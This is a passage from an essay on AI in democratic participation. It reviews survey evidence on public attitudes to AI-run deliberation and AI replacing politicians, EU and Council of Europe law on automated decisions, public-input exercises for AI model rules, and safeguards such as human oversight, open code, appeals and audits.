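Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether AI would put people off taking part in online discussions. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included choosing participants, summarising contributions and checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, people rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated its likely quality by responding to five statements, such as "I trust this process".

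| | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part (above the midpoint) | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good quality (above the midpoint) | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this gap the "AI penalty". AI lowered willingness by an average of 0.30 points on the seven-point scale, a modest drop given the spread of answers (a standard deviation of about two points). People preferred to leave tasks such as summarising contributions, mapping arguments and adding up opinions to humans, and these are the tasks that Consult and the Habermas Machine do. Of the 761 people who had at least once shown almost no interest in an AI-run session, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

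The penalty varied with people's existing views of AI. Each additional point of concern about its risks, on another seven-point scale, widened the gap in willingness by 0.13. Someone two points more worried than average would mark the AI version down by about 0.56, and someone two points less worried by about 0.04. People who saw large benefits in AI, or who thought it could have a personality or a sense of humour, also penalised it less. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that AI may create a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not.

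The divide is more troubling than the average fall. A city that lost 16% of its willing participants, as these figures imply, could make up the number by inviting about 19% more people, but the group would still include too few who distrust AI. Those residents are the most likely to object to how the software summarises a discussion, so their absence would make the process look more widely accepted than it is. Quotas for age and education would not correct this, but a city could set a quota for attitudes to AI, as the Global Assembly did for attitudes to climate change, provided enough sceptics volunteered.

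The experiment measured only what people said they would do. In a preprint of the study, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that people in full-time work expressed more interest than others, although they presumably have less time. They suggest that time may matter only when people have to give it up. The design may also have exaggerated the penalty, because everyone read about both AI and human organisers and could compare them, whereas a real invitation would describe only one. On the other hand, studies like the Habermas Machine's would miss a penalty at the point of invitation, because their participants had already agreed to take part and were paid. The two findings are compatible, since people may be wary of an AI mediator until they have used one.

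Results from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, seem to suggest that AI could encourage participation instead. Round 9 of its Global Dialogues, held after August 2025, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. About 77% said that a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to take part. When asked who should help them decide how to spend local taxes, 48% chose AI and 28% a human.

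The participants came from an online research panel, and 67% were under 35, so they were probably more at ease with AI than the German sample. A report on how a decision affects one's own household is also attractive whoever writes it. But AI also had a different role in the German study, where it ran a discussion and handled what other people had said, while here it worked for the person answering. Residents may well welcome an assistant that explains a budget and still stay away from a meeting where software selects which arguments to highlight.

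AI may not be the main obstacle. In the same round, nearly half said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything. São Paulo's participatory budget lost 86% of its votes in four years without using AI, a far bigger fall than the German experiment would predict.

### How many people would let AI replace politicians?

Some people might accept a loss of control because they would rather have AI in charge. Surveys have suggested this since at least 2019, when IE University in Spain published *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, based on a survey in eight countries. Its 2021 survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries. *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (Rasmussen Reports, 2025) describes a poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39.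 *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analyses answers from 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan.

| Survey | When | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, Europe | 2019 | AI making important decisions about running the country | 25% would prefer it |
| NBC Washington on IE University, Europe | 2021 | Having fewer members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI | 51% in favour |
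| Pickering and colleagues, UK | November 2024 | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Nearly 80% "do not support at all" |
| Rasmussen Reports, US voters under 40 | October–November 2025 | Taking power from most lawmakers and letting AI control most policy decisions | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries | After August 2025 | AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% agree |
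| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries | After August 2025 | How they would most like community decisions handled | 3.7% choose an AI deciding for them |

A sizeable minority is open to the idea, but its size depends heavily on the question. European support seemed to double between 2019 and 2021, but the 2021 question was about giving an AI some seats in a parliament that would still have human members. It also offered fewer politicians, which may be popular by itself. IE University nevertheless announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their MPs with robots. In the United Kingdom, about one person in three preferred AI in 2019, but when Pickering and colleagues asked five years later, nearly four in five rejected it outright. Opinion may have changed, but the two surveys also used different questions.

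The last two rows of the table come from the same survey, and the gap between them is the most informative result. More than a third of participants thought AI could decide better than their representatives, but hardly anyone wanted it to decide for them. About half wanted an AI that would help them understand the issues while they made the decision. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 66% said it should never set the rules that everyone lives under. One widely shared reason was that decisions affect humans and not AI. This is close to the distinction that philosophers such as Estlund draw between deciding well and having the right to decide.

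The proportion who think AI would decide better has not risen either. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38% from an earlier round in 2025, about the same as the later 36.6%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions than their government representatives. Someone who read only that phrase would probably think a majority held this view.

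König and Wenzelburger (2026), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, ask whether the 2019 result reflects trust in machines or dissatisfaction with politicians. IE University itself read it as disillusion, according to Karanasiou (2020), in *The rise and fall of participatory democracy*. If dissatisfaction were the whole explanation, people who distrust their government should be the keenest on AI, but Pickering and colleagues did not find this. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI take decisions, and in the United Kingdom trust made no clear difference. However, their question did not ask people to choose between AI and politicians, so it may have attracted fewer protest answers.

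The American poll calls for more caution. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored it and presented the results as a warning about young people's "AI strong man mentality". In the same poll, 35% supported giving an AI control of all the world's largest militaries, with the stated purpose of reducing deaths in war. This suggests that some people agreed with the hopeful description without thinking much about the proposal. Support looks weaker when surveys ask about trust. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters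 such as parole or hiring without human supervision.

### Do people object more when values are at stake?

If citizens recognised normative decisions and guarded them, they should resist automation most where values matter most. Several studies are consistent with this. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) found that the same British and Japanese publics were fairly open to AI doing routine administrative work, but less so when decisions were complex or left room for discretion. In experiments within a national American survey, Raviv (2025) found that people accepted automated decisions more readily when the purpose was to help someone rather than punish them, and when the system drew conclusions about groups rather than individuals.

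These findings don't fully separate values from facts. Punishing someone involves a moral judgement, but a mistake also does more harm, and people may want more care when more is at stake. Raviv's result about groups also raises a difficulty for participation. Deciding which district gets a clinic is a choice between values, but because it helps a group, it is the kind of decision people seem most willing to automate.

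*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) studied reactions to the use of AI in decisions about the European Union's budget. In a preregistered online experiment, 572 people each judged one arrangement, in which the decision was made by EU institutions as it is now, by an AI system alone, or by both together. People rated the AI alone lowest on every measure of legitimacy. They rated the combined arrangement as highly as the existing one on the quality of the process and the results, so keeping humans involved removed much of the objection to AI. But they still thought the combined arrangement was less democratic than the existing one and gave citizens less say.

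*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment with about 200 people in the United Kingdom and Germany. Participants earned money from a series of tasks, then chose whether a human or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute it fairly between pairs of them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, but participants rated its decisions less favourably than the human's.

The result shows that people will sometimes let software settle a question of fairness. But the human alternative was a stranger with no claim to represent them, and the stakes were small. People choosing between an algorithm and a council they had elected might decide differently. The low ratings also suggest that a city could win a vote to adopt a formula and still face anger when the results arrived, as Boston did.

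König's 2023 study of German citizens, as summarised by Pickering and colleagues, found that people who favour participatory or liberal forms of democracy are more sceptical of AI in political decisions, especially when it has more authority. People who judge governments mainly by results are more open to it. So automation may put off some of the residents who value participation most and would otherwise be the first to volunteer.

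### Can officials escape blame by pointing to an algorithm?

Burnham thought ministers hand over decisions partly to avoid blame, and Boris Johnson's phrase "mutant algorithm" looked like an attempt to shift blame to software. If such attempts work, they would help explain why conflict fades, because angry citizens would have nobody to be angry with.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, ran two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples, asking about judges who receive advice from an algorithm. Ethicists had worried that the public would punish judges for departing from the algorithm's recommendation, which would pressure them to follow it. The researchers found no support for the expected effects on blame, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm.

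Real judges may nevertheless believe that a recommendation protects them. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that a lenient recommendation from the algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a decision that turns out badly if the algorithm recommended it. Her data do not prove this motive, since judges may also follow a recommendation because they think it is right.

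If both findings hold, an algorithm can take over much of a decision without giving the official any real protection from the public. That would support the second link in the depoliticisation argument, in which choices move into a system, and weaken the fourth. But everyone in the experiments knew who the judge was and that an algorithm had given advice. If software quietly merged a resident's proposal with another, the resident would not know there was anyone to blame.

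### Automation as a subject of politics

Some scholars of digital participation think the warning overstates technology's influence. They argue that democracies are always renegotiating rights and institutions and that machine learning is still changing, so its effect on political participation isn't fixed in advance. People can campaign over biased models or automated decisions, as they did over working hours and pollution. According to TU Kaiserslautern's summary of another article by König and Wenzelburger, AI can either reduce or increase the gaps in what citizens and decision-makers know, depending on how a society uses it.

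There is good evidence that this negotiation happens. Organisations such as AlgorithmWatch in Germany and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain now exist largely to scrutinise automated systems. Pickering and colleagues point to the Netherlands, where public concern about software for detecting welfare fraud led to legal challenges and the suspension of programmes. In the Japanese city of Tama, voters made a public decision about automation in 2018 when they elected a human mayor over an "AI" candidate whose campaign aimed to replace politicians entirely by 2050.

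Attitudes to AI are also starting to follow party lines in some places. In Pickering and colleagues' British sample, people on the right were more favourable both to AI advising MPs and to AI replacing them, while in Japan ideology made little difference. A party dispute over AI would be the plainest form of repoliticisation, since voters could choose between programmes with more or less automation. But if one side came to distrust AI, an assembly that used it to summarise discussions might look partisan before it met.

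The weakness of the hopeful view is that people can only negotiate over what they notice. Individuals learn of welfare investigations and exam grades through letters addressed to them, but no one gets a letter about how a consultation report words a theme. Organisations that scrutinise algorithms have limited staff and tend to pick cases with identifiable victims. So for some systems, the chance to negotiate is mostly theoretical.

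### The missing comparison

None of these surveys and experiments followed a real public process that ran both with and without an automated step. A study that did would need to measure who takes part, what gets onto the agenda and whether dissent survives. Asking people about their intentions cannot measure the last two, because respondents do not see which proposals a system left out.

São Paulo would be a good place for an experiment. The city could choose 16 of its 32 districts at random, give them an AI assistant for drafting and sorting proposals, and leave the other 16 unchanged. Researchers could then compare the age, income and attitudes to AI of the people who took part in each group. They could also count how many proposals that conflict with the city's plans reached the ballot, and check whether the published summaries still contained residents' objections. Random choice is important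 because, if the city had introduced the assistant everywhere in 2021, the fall in votes that followed would have looked like proof of the AI penalty.

With an average of 190 votes per district, a fall of the size that the German study suggests would be hard to tell from ordinary variation, so a one-year trial would be too short. If the depoliticisation argument is right, conflict should also fade as people get used to the assistant, and a longer trial would be needed to test this because the assistant would still be new to them in the first year.

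## Who should decide which parts of a decision are automated?

If São Paulo ran such a trial, somebody would have to decide, before any resident used the assistant, which tasks it would take over. Officials and contractors usually make this choice, and they may not notice that they are making it. Scholars and campaigners have made several proposals about which tasks to automate, and each also implies who should decide.

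### Citizens set the goals and machines find the means

O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation depended on this division of labour, and the political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a similar one, in which citizens choose what their society should aim at and experts work out how to get there. This suits people who care about results and have no time to study methods. It also suits complicated problems, and Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, finds it hard to imagine running modern societies without algorithmic processes.

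The objection is that choosing the means also decides questions of value. Suppose a town votes to halve serious road injuries, from 40 a year to 20, and software finds two plans that would do it. Speed cameras would cost €1 million and bring in more than that in fines, mostly from people who drive in from the outskirts because no bus runs there. Rebuilding the worst junctions would cost €6 million and close the high street for a year. Residents who all support the goal could still disagree about which plan to choose. If the software were set to minimise cost, it would select the cameras, and drivers from the outskirts would pay most of the fines without anyone having decided that they should.

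Defenders can reply that every complaint about means is another goal. Residents could tell the software to limit what any one district pays in fines, and it would look for a plan within that limit. This works for concerns people think of in advance, but Boston's families did not know to rule out a two-hour change to the school day until they saw one. More capable software could make this problem worse, because it searches more widely and is more likely to find a plan that nobody thought to forbid. It could also help, since a good LLM can predict many objections and ask residents about them before the search begins.

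A better version of the idea treats the goals as provisional, as the American kidney committee did when it changed its goal after patients had seen the modelled results. Citizens then have to examine the means as well, at least when a plan would change something they care about, so the work is no longer divided between goals and means. Few people would do that much work for a minor decision such as a bus timetable.

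### Keeping decisions about values with people

Sousa and colleagues' warning implies a stricter rule, that people should make normative decisions and software should be used only for the rest. This rule is hard to apply because most decisions mix technical questions with questions of fairness, so a department that wants to use software can nearly always describe the task as technical.

European regulators have had to try this kind of sorting for the courts. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law regulating AI by risk, classes software as high-risk if it helps judges to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples. Software that transcribes a hearing is outside the category, but could fall within it if it also summarised the key arguments. Software that sorts new claims into types, such as contract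 or inheritance, is exempt because the task is narrow or preparatory. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether the court should admit the claim, even if court staff review the recommendation.

These distinctions are sensible, and a city could apply them to a citizens' assembly by automating the transcript and leaving the summary to people. But they do not catch everything. In São Paulo, sorting residents' requests into categories could change what somebody had asked for, even though it looks like a narrow procedural task.

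Two principles in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would help with such cases. First, adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's category, because the system still has the same purpose. Second, several AI tools count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision, so nobody can avoid the rules by splitting the work into parts that look harmless. Under the second principle, three tools that categorise, merge and rank proposals in a participatory budget would look much more important together than any of them does alone.

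Sorting questions into technical and normative ones is itself a choice between values, and if officials do it alone, citizens gain very little power from being left the normative ones. A city could count a question as normative whenever a substantial number of the people affected dispute the answer after seeing its consequences. That test would have classed Boston's school start times as normative and its bus routes as technical. It would still miss choices whose consequences nobody sees.

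### The power to refuse a system

Most participation in technology invites people to improve a system that somebody else has already decided to build. Amsterdam welcomed its Participation Council's advice on the city's welfare model, but went ahead with the model despite the council's objection to having one. A third position is that those affected should have the power to refuse a system or to end it later.

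In the workplace, helping to improve a technology has differed from being able to refuse it. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues) traces participatory design to the Scandinavian labour movement of the 1970s, when unions and researchers began to develop technology around workers' skills and interests. The method spread to North America in the 1990s and to other groups, such as patients and school children. By 1992 critics were already pointing out that it had changed little in workplaces. German labour law gives employees a firmer say, since an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Several American cities likewise require their elected councils to approve new police surveillance technology, and in 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments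 from using facial recognition.

So a power of refusal is practical, but it raises the question of who counts as affected. In Amsterdam, the system scored people's benefit applications, but taxpayers were affected too, because they paid for the benefits and the mistakes. If every affected group had a veto, very little would change, and old arrangements also harm people, as Boston's school timetable did. People voting on whether to refuse a system should therefore also see how the existing process performs.

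An expiry date for an automated system may be a reasonable compromise. The system would stop after, say, two years unless a body that includes the people affected votes to renew it. Its supporters would then have to make their case with evidence from real use. But people could suffer two years of harm before that vote.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) shows why access to a tool is a poor substitute for the power to decide what it automates. It separates four meanings of "democratising AI": letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and giving the public a say in how it is governed. These aims can conflict, because a public with a say may vote to restrict a system. A city that gives every resident an AI assistant has widened use, but has not given residents any more say over whether the assistant should screen their proposals.

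The power to end an automated system is also less useful once the old process no longer exists. If a council has dismissed the analysts who used to read consultation responses, switching off the software may mean that nobody reads the responses.

### Who owns the tools?

The fourth position is that private ownership of the tools has often settled which parts of a decision are automated before anyone asks. *Participation in Privatised Digital Systems* (Almada and Lopes, 2024) reports on a project that studied private companies' role in education, border control and the justice system. Arrangements between public bodies and suppliers rarely, if ever, mentioned participation. Without a requirement to consult the public, each company could decide whether to do so. The authorities made no substantial effort in any of the cases to involve citizens in deciding whether to privatise the service.

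Deciding whether to hand a service to a company needs no technical training, so Almada and Lopes call the exclusion of citizens from that decision "a political choice, not a technical one". They accept that the systems' complexity, which officials might cite to justify the exclusion, is a real barrier to examining the software.

In *Digital governance and the privatization of democracy*, Mokrosinska and Kröger argue more broadly that digital government gives technology companies power over public matters without public scrutiny and brings their business models into policymaking. They want public control of the tools through law and public institutions. Panagopoulou adds that a few companies control almost every stage of AI development, from computing infrastructure to training data, and suggests cooperatives as an alternative.

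Public ownership did not protect participants in the English and Brazilian cases, which counts against the idea that ownership comes first. Ofqual, a public regulator, used its own grading model, and the goal that caused the trouble came from a minister. São Paulo's participation website runs on free software from another city council, yet residents had little control over what happened to their proposals.

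Ownership probably matters more for less visible things, such as whether a city can read and change a tool's instructions, or leave the supplier without losing its records. Even Consult, which British civil servants built, needs an LLM, and few governments train their own. If the LLM's developer updates the model, that could change how Consult words its summaries of residents' objections, without anyone in government having decided on the change.

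An elected council seems the right body to choose what a city automates, because it can weigh one group's objections against another's and voters can remove it. But it would have to choose openly, before signing a contract, and the people affected would need some way to make it reconsider. Otherwise a council's approval of "a digital participation platform" could hide many separate choices about what the software does.

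### What European law requires

European law does more to protect people when a system makes a decision about them than when they are trying to influence a public decision. The AI Act, for example, allows high-risk systems but sets requirements for their providers on matters such as risk management and human oversight. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. It includes software that evaluates students' learning outcomes or people's eligibility for essential public benefits, so a model like Amsterdam's would probably count as high-risk.

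The entry relevant to public participation is point 8(b), which covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, if people are directly exposed to the system's output. A tool that sorts consultation responses does not fit, since there is no vote to influence. The Commission's examples of covered and excluded systems do not include consultation tools. The closest example is software that sociological agencies use to collect, analyse and present information objectively, which is excluded. So the high-risk rules very probably do not apply to tools like Consult.

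Software that helps people vote is harder to classify. The Commission counts voter advice applications that use AI as high-risk, because they can steer people towards a party. A software agent that recommended how to vote in an election would probably be high-risk for the same reason. The rule covers local votes, and attempts to change turnout as well as choices. If a participatory budget counted as a local referendum, a recommendation system designed to get more residents to vote, like the one Sousa and colleagues suggest, could fall under the rule. The Commission's guidance on point 8(b) does not mention participatory budgets, so cities will need legal advice.

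The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* welcomes the guidelines but reports an earlier worry that few systems would meet the intention requirement. The uses it lists as needing clarification concern elections and do not include consultation tools either. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

The EU has also delayed the rules. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, and the first appeared only in October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act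 demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says Brussels has mostly bought itself time.

Some lighter duties already apply to participation. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. An authority that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council could therefore publish an AI summary of a consultation without a label if an official had checked it and the council took editorial responsibility.

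The Act gives the public almost no part in designing the systems. Ullstein and colleagues searched its preamble for words connected with participation, compared these with the binding articles, and found no duty beyond informing people. The article on assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights does not mention participation, and the only article that explicitly suggests involving stakeholders concerns voluntary codes of conduct. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes slightly further by requiring organisations that assess the risks of processing personal data to seek the views of the people concerned, but only "where appropriate".

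Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, a person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still apply when an official simply follows a score. Britain has since relaxed its own version, except for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

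Article 22 of the GDPR helps a person when a program stops their benefits. It does little for 200 residents whose request for drainage never reaches the ballot, because they share the loss and no single resident suffers a legal effect. The English duty to consider consultation responses conscientiously would help them more, but only if they had made the request in response to a consultation.

The AI Act's high-risk entry for democratic processes covers only elections and referendums. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that also covers public debate and consultation. Article 5 requires states to take measures that seek to protect democratic processes when AI is in use, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Under Article 19, states "shall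 seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation, "as appropriate". States must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, which is the closest the convention comes to the power of refusal. This wording gives governments wide discretion, and a resident would be unlikely to win a case by relying on it.

The convention does not yet seem to be in force. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Albania's signature in June brought the number of signatories to 21. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial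 Intelligence* records the EU's ratification but gives no date for when the convention takes effect for the EU.

### Asking the public which values AI models should follow

None of these laws gives citizens a vote on how an LLM should handle a disputed subject. The company that trains the model decides this, and its choices can affect every council that uses the model to summarise an argument. Two companies have asked members of the public for their views.

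Anthropic trained its model Claude partly with a "constitution", which in 2023 was a list of principles that the model used to judge and revise its own answers. That year Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit behind the Global Dialogues surveys, to draft a constitution from public input. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region, voted on short statements on the online platform Polis and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the team turned the widely supported statements into a public constitution.

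About half of the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on being accessible to people with disabilities. Participants formed two groups with different outlooks, and the team left out statements that lacked support in both, including some on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences. That was a practical way to produce one list, but some of the clearest conflicts of values never reached the model.

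Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. Users found them about equally helpful and harmless, and they did similarly well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in nine areas, such as disability and age, on a standard test of stereotypes. However, it was a research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic's staff, with feedback from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

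In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams grants of $100,000 each to design ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it ran its own exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. It also rejected some suggestions. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let models write political content tailored to particular people, but the company kept its restriction because it feared large-scale targeting.

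Both companies chose the participants and the questions, and decided what to do with the answers. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs. She put consultation in the middle, under "tokenism", and reserved the top three rungs for processes in which citizens hold real power. The companies' exercises belong on the consultation rung. Critics call such projects participation-washing, and some also call them exploitative, because companies get help improving a product from people who have no share in it. Ullstein and colleagues think the criticism is partly justified, and point out that the choice of whom to include can reinforce existing inequalities of power.

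The companies answer that they never presented these exercises as votes. When OpenAI announced the grants, it said the results were not meant to be binding for now. Anthropic called its project an early experiment and published a list of the subjective choices its researchers had made. The companies can also argue that without such exercises their staff would decide alone, and that a company responsible for a dangerous product cannot let a sample of 1,000 people set its safety rules. The rejected suggestion on political content supports this last argument somewhat, since OpenAI was the more cautious side.

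The charge of participation-washing does not fit Anthropic's experiment very well, because the company published a constitution that differed from its own and showed that a model trained on it did better on one measure. The charge would fit if either company used these exercises to suggest that the public had approved how its current models behave.

A more serious complaint is that participants could say how a chatbot should behave, much as Amsterdam's council could advise on the welfare model, but had no say in whether the company should release a more powerful system or who should profit from it. Seger and colleagues would count those as questions of governance too. Neither company had to give up much in response to the public's answers, either. A company could commit in advance to either adopt any principle supported by, say, 80% of participants in each opinion group or publish its reasons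 for refusing. OpenAI has already explained why it rejected certain suggestions.

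## Which safeguards keep a process that uses AI open to challenge?

A council that chooses openly what to automate will still make some mistakes, and residents need a practical way to notice them and have them corrected. Sousa and colleagues list the safeguards that scholars usually recommend. Managers should take ultimate responsibility for what automated systems produce, without blaming the technology. Cities should prefer open-source software, publish their data, set up advisory councils, commission independent audits and let people report errors. They should also keep offline ways of taking part and train staff to run the tools. São Paulo's programme does not use AI, so the case study could not test how well these safeguards protect against AI's risks, but it shows how some of them work in a large city.

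### A person who answers for the result

When an automated process goes wrong, officials can blame the software and the supplier can blame the officials. Dean (2023) warns in *Participatory Governance in the Digital Age* that this makes it harder for citizens to know where to complain. Naming a responsible manager before the process starts gives them someone to complain to and costs almost nothing. But a manager can sign a consultation report with no way to tell whether it is right.

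Many governments therefore want a person to check the software's work, which is known as keeping a "human in the loop". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for this. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably. He thinks the policies can also do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and leaving junior staff to take the blame when it fails.

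Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Dean expects the same of overworked officials, who may accept an algorithm's judgement without question if rejecting it means filling in a form.

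People also reject correct advice from algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Only 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets followed incorrect advice from an algorithm, while about 45% of both groups rejected correct advice. This is good evidence that people do not simply obey machines, but it does not make them good overseers. An official who distrusts the software may dismiss its correct warning that a bridge is too low for fire engines.

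These figures concern advice that people could see, but the worst mistake in a consultation may be to omit a theme entirely, which gives the official nothing to accept or reject. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues from a small experiment with one model and one task that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Suppose a council's software sends officials only the responses it classifies with low confidence. If it files forty warnings about the bridge under "noise" with high confidence, even an attentive reviewer will never see them.

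Even a reviewer who sees everything can usually correct only individual outputs. In England in 2020, someone checking each student's grade against the formula would have found almost nothing wrong, because the problem was the goal the formula served. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the operator and should also cover whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. That is a better test for a consultation too, and most of the other safeguards are meant to help a consultation pass it.

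### Open code and published data

Residents cannot challenge a system whose workings are secret. Participation platforms are fairly transparent. São Paulo's website runs on free software called Consul, and Barcelona's experiments made a similar open-source platform, Decidim, well known. Anyone can read, change and reuse such software. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) reports that more than 250 cities and organisations use Consul, and that the ten platforms rated highest by People Powered, an organisation that promotes participatory democracy, are all open source.

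São Paulo shows that access to the code is not enough to make a process open. The city publishes every proposal and feasibility analysis, so residents can look up why it refused a particular playground. But it does not release the proposals in open formats, and the website has no dashboard of overall results. Residents therefore cannot easily find out how often the city refused playgrounds in poor districts, or whether one outdated plan caused most of the refusals. Reading the code would not help, because the R$10 million limit and the plans come from officials.

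AI makes openness harder to achieve. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) lists AI as planned for Consul, and the OECD says a consortium led by the Consul Democracy Foundation is developing the tools. An AI system has several layers, including its code, documentation, training data and weights (the numbers the model learned in training). A developer can publish some layers and withhold others, so the OECD warns that the label "open-source AI" may mislead. Even if a developer publishes every layer, residents may not be able to answer their questions. The UK government's Consult tool is open source, but nobody could learn from its code that it had dropped the warnings about the bridge, because that depends on how an LLM reads those particular responses.

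Publishing the responses would help more. A residents' group could search 2,000 of them for "fire engine" in a minute, or have another LLM sort them and compare the results. The council would first have to remove anything that identifies people, which is difficult when somebody describes a rare illness on a street of ten houses. Somebody would also have to do the checking. Dean cites research which found that governments in the United States and the United Kingdom abolished some regulators partly because they expected the public to audit open data instead.

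### A right of appeal

People can use published information to find errors and an appeal to ask for them to be corrected. The Dutch government launched a public register of its algorithms in 2022, with guidance on how to object to decisions based on them. The OECD reports that 53% of the 19 national AI strategies it examined in 2022 proposed specific ways to oversee systems and correct mistakes, although these proposals are not evidence that the methods work.

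A little evidence comes from São Paulo, where 18% of appeals changed the city's decision, but those appeals concerned decisions by officials. An appeal against an AI summary would have to work differently, because nobody receives a refusal that they could challenge. A council could let respondents ask for a person to reread their response without seeing the themes the software assigned to it.

Appeals correct one case at a time. If the list of themes has no entry for the bridge, all forty people who mentioned it might have to complain, each thinking the software had made an isolated mistake. A council can reopen the whole list when several people appeal on the same grounds. Appeals don't help people who never learn of a decision, such as the hillside residents who didn't ask for drainage because a drafting assistant steered them away from it.

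### Audits and advisory councils

An independent auditor can look for errors that nobody has complained about by reading a random sample of responses without seeing the software's work. A sample is likely to reveal a mistake that affects many responses but miss one that affects only a few, so a council also needs to search separately for rare, decisive points.

An audit also needs consequences. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies a system's assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. In a consultation, officials might have to read every response themselves if the audit finds more than three reasons missing from the list of themes. *Beyond accuracy* also points out that one public body may both justify and scrutinise the system. A council that did both could keep perfect records without ever hearing an outside objection.

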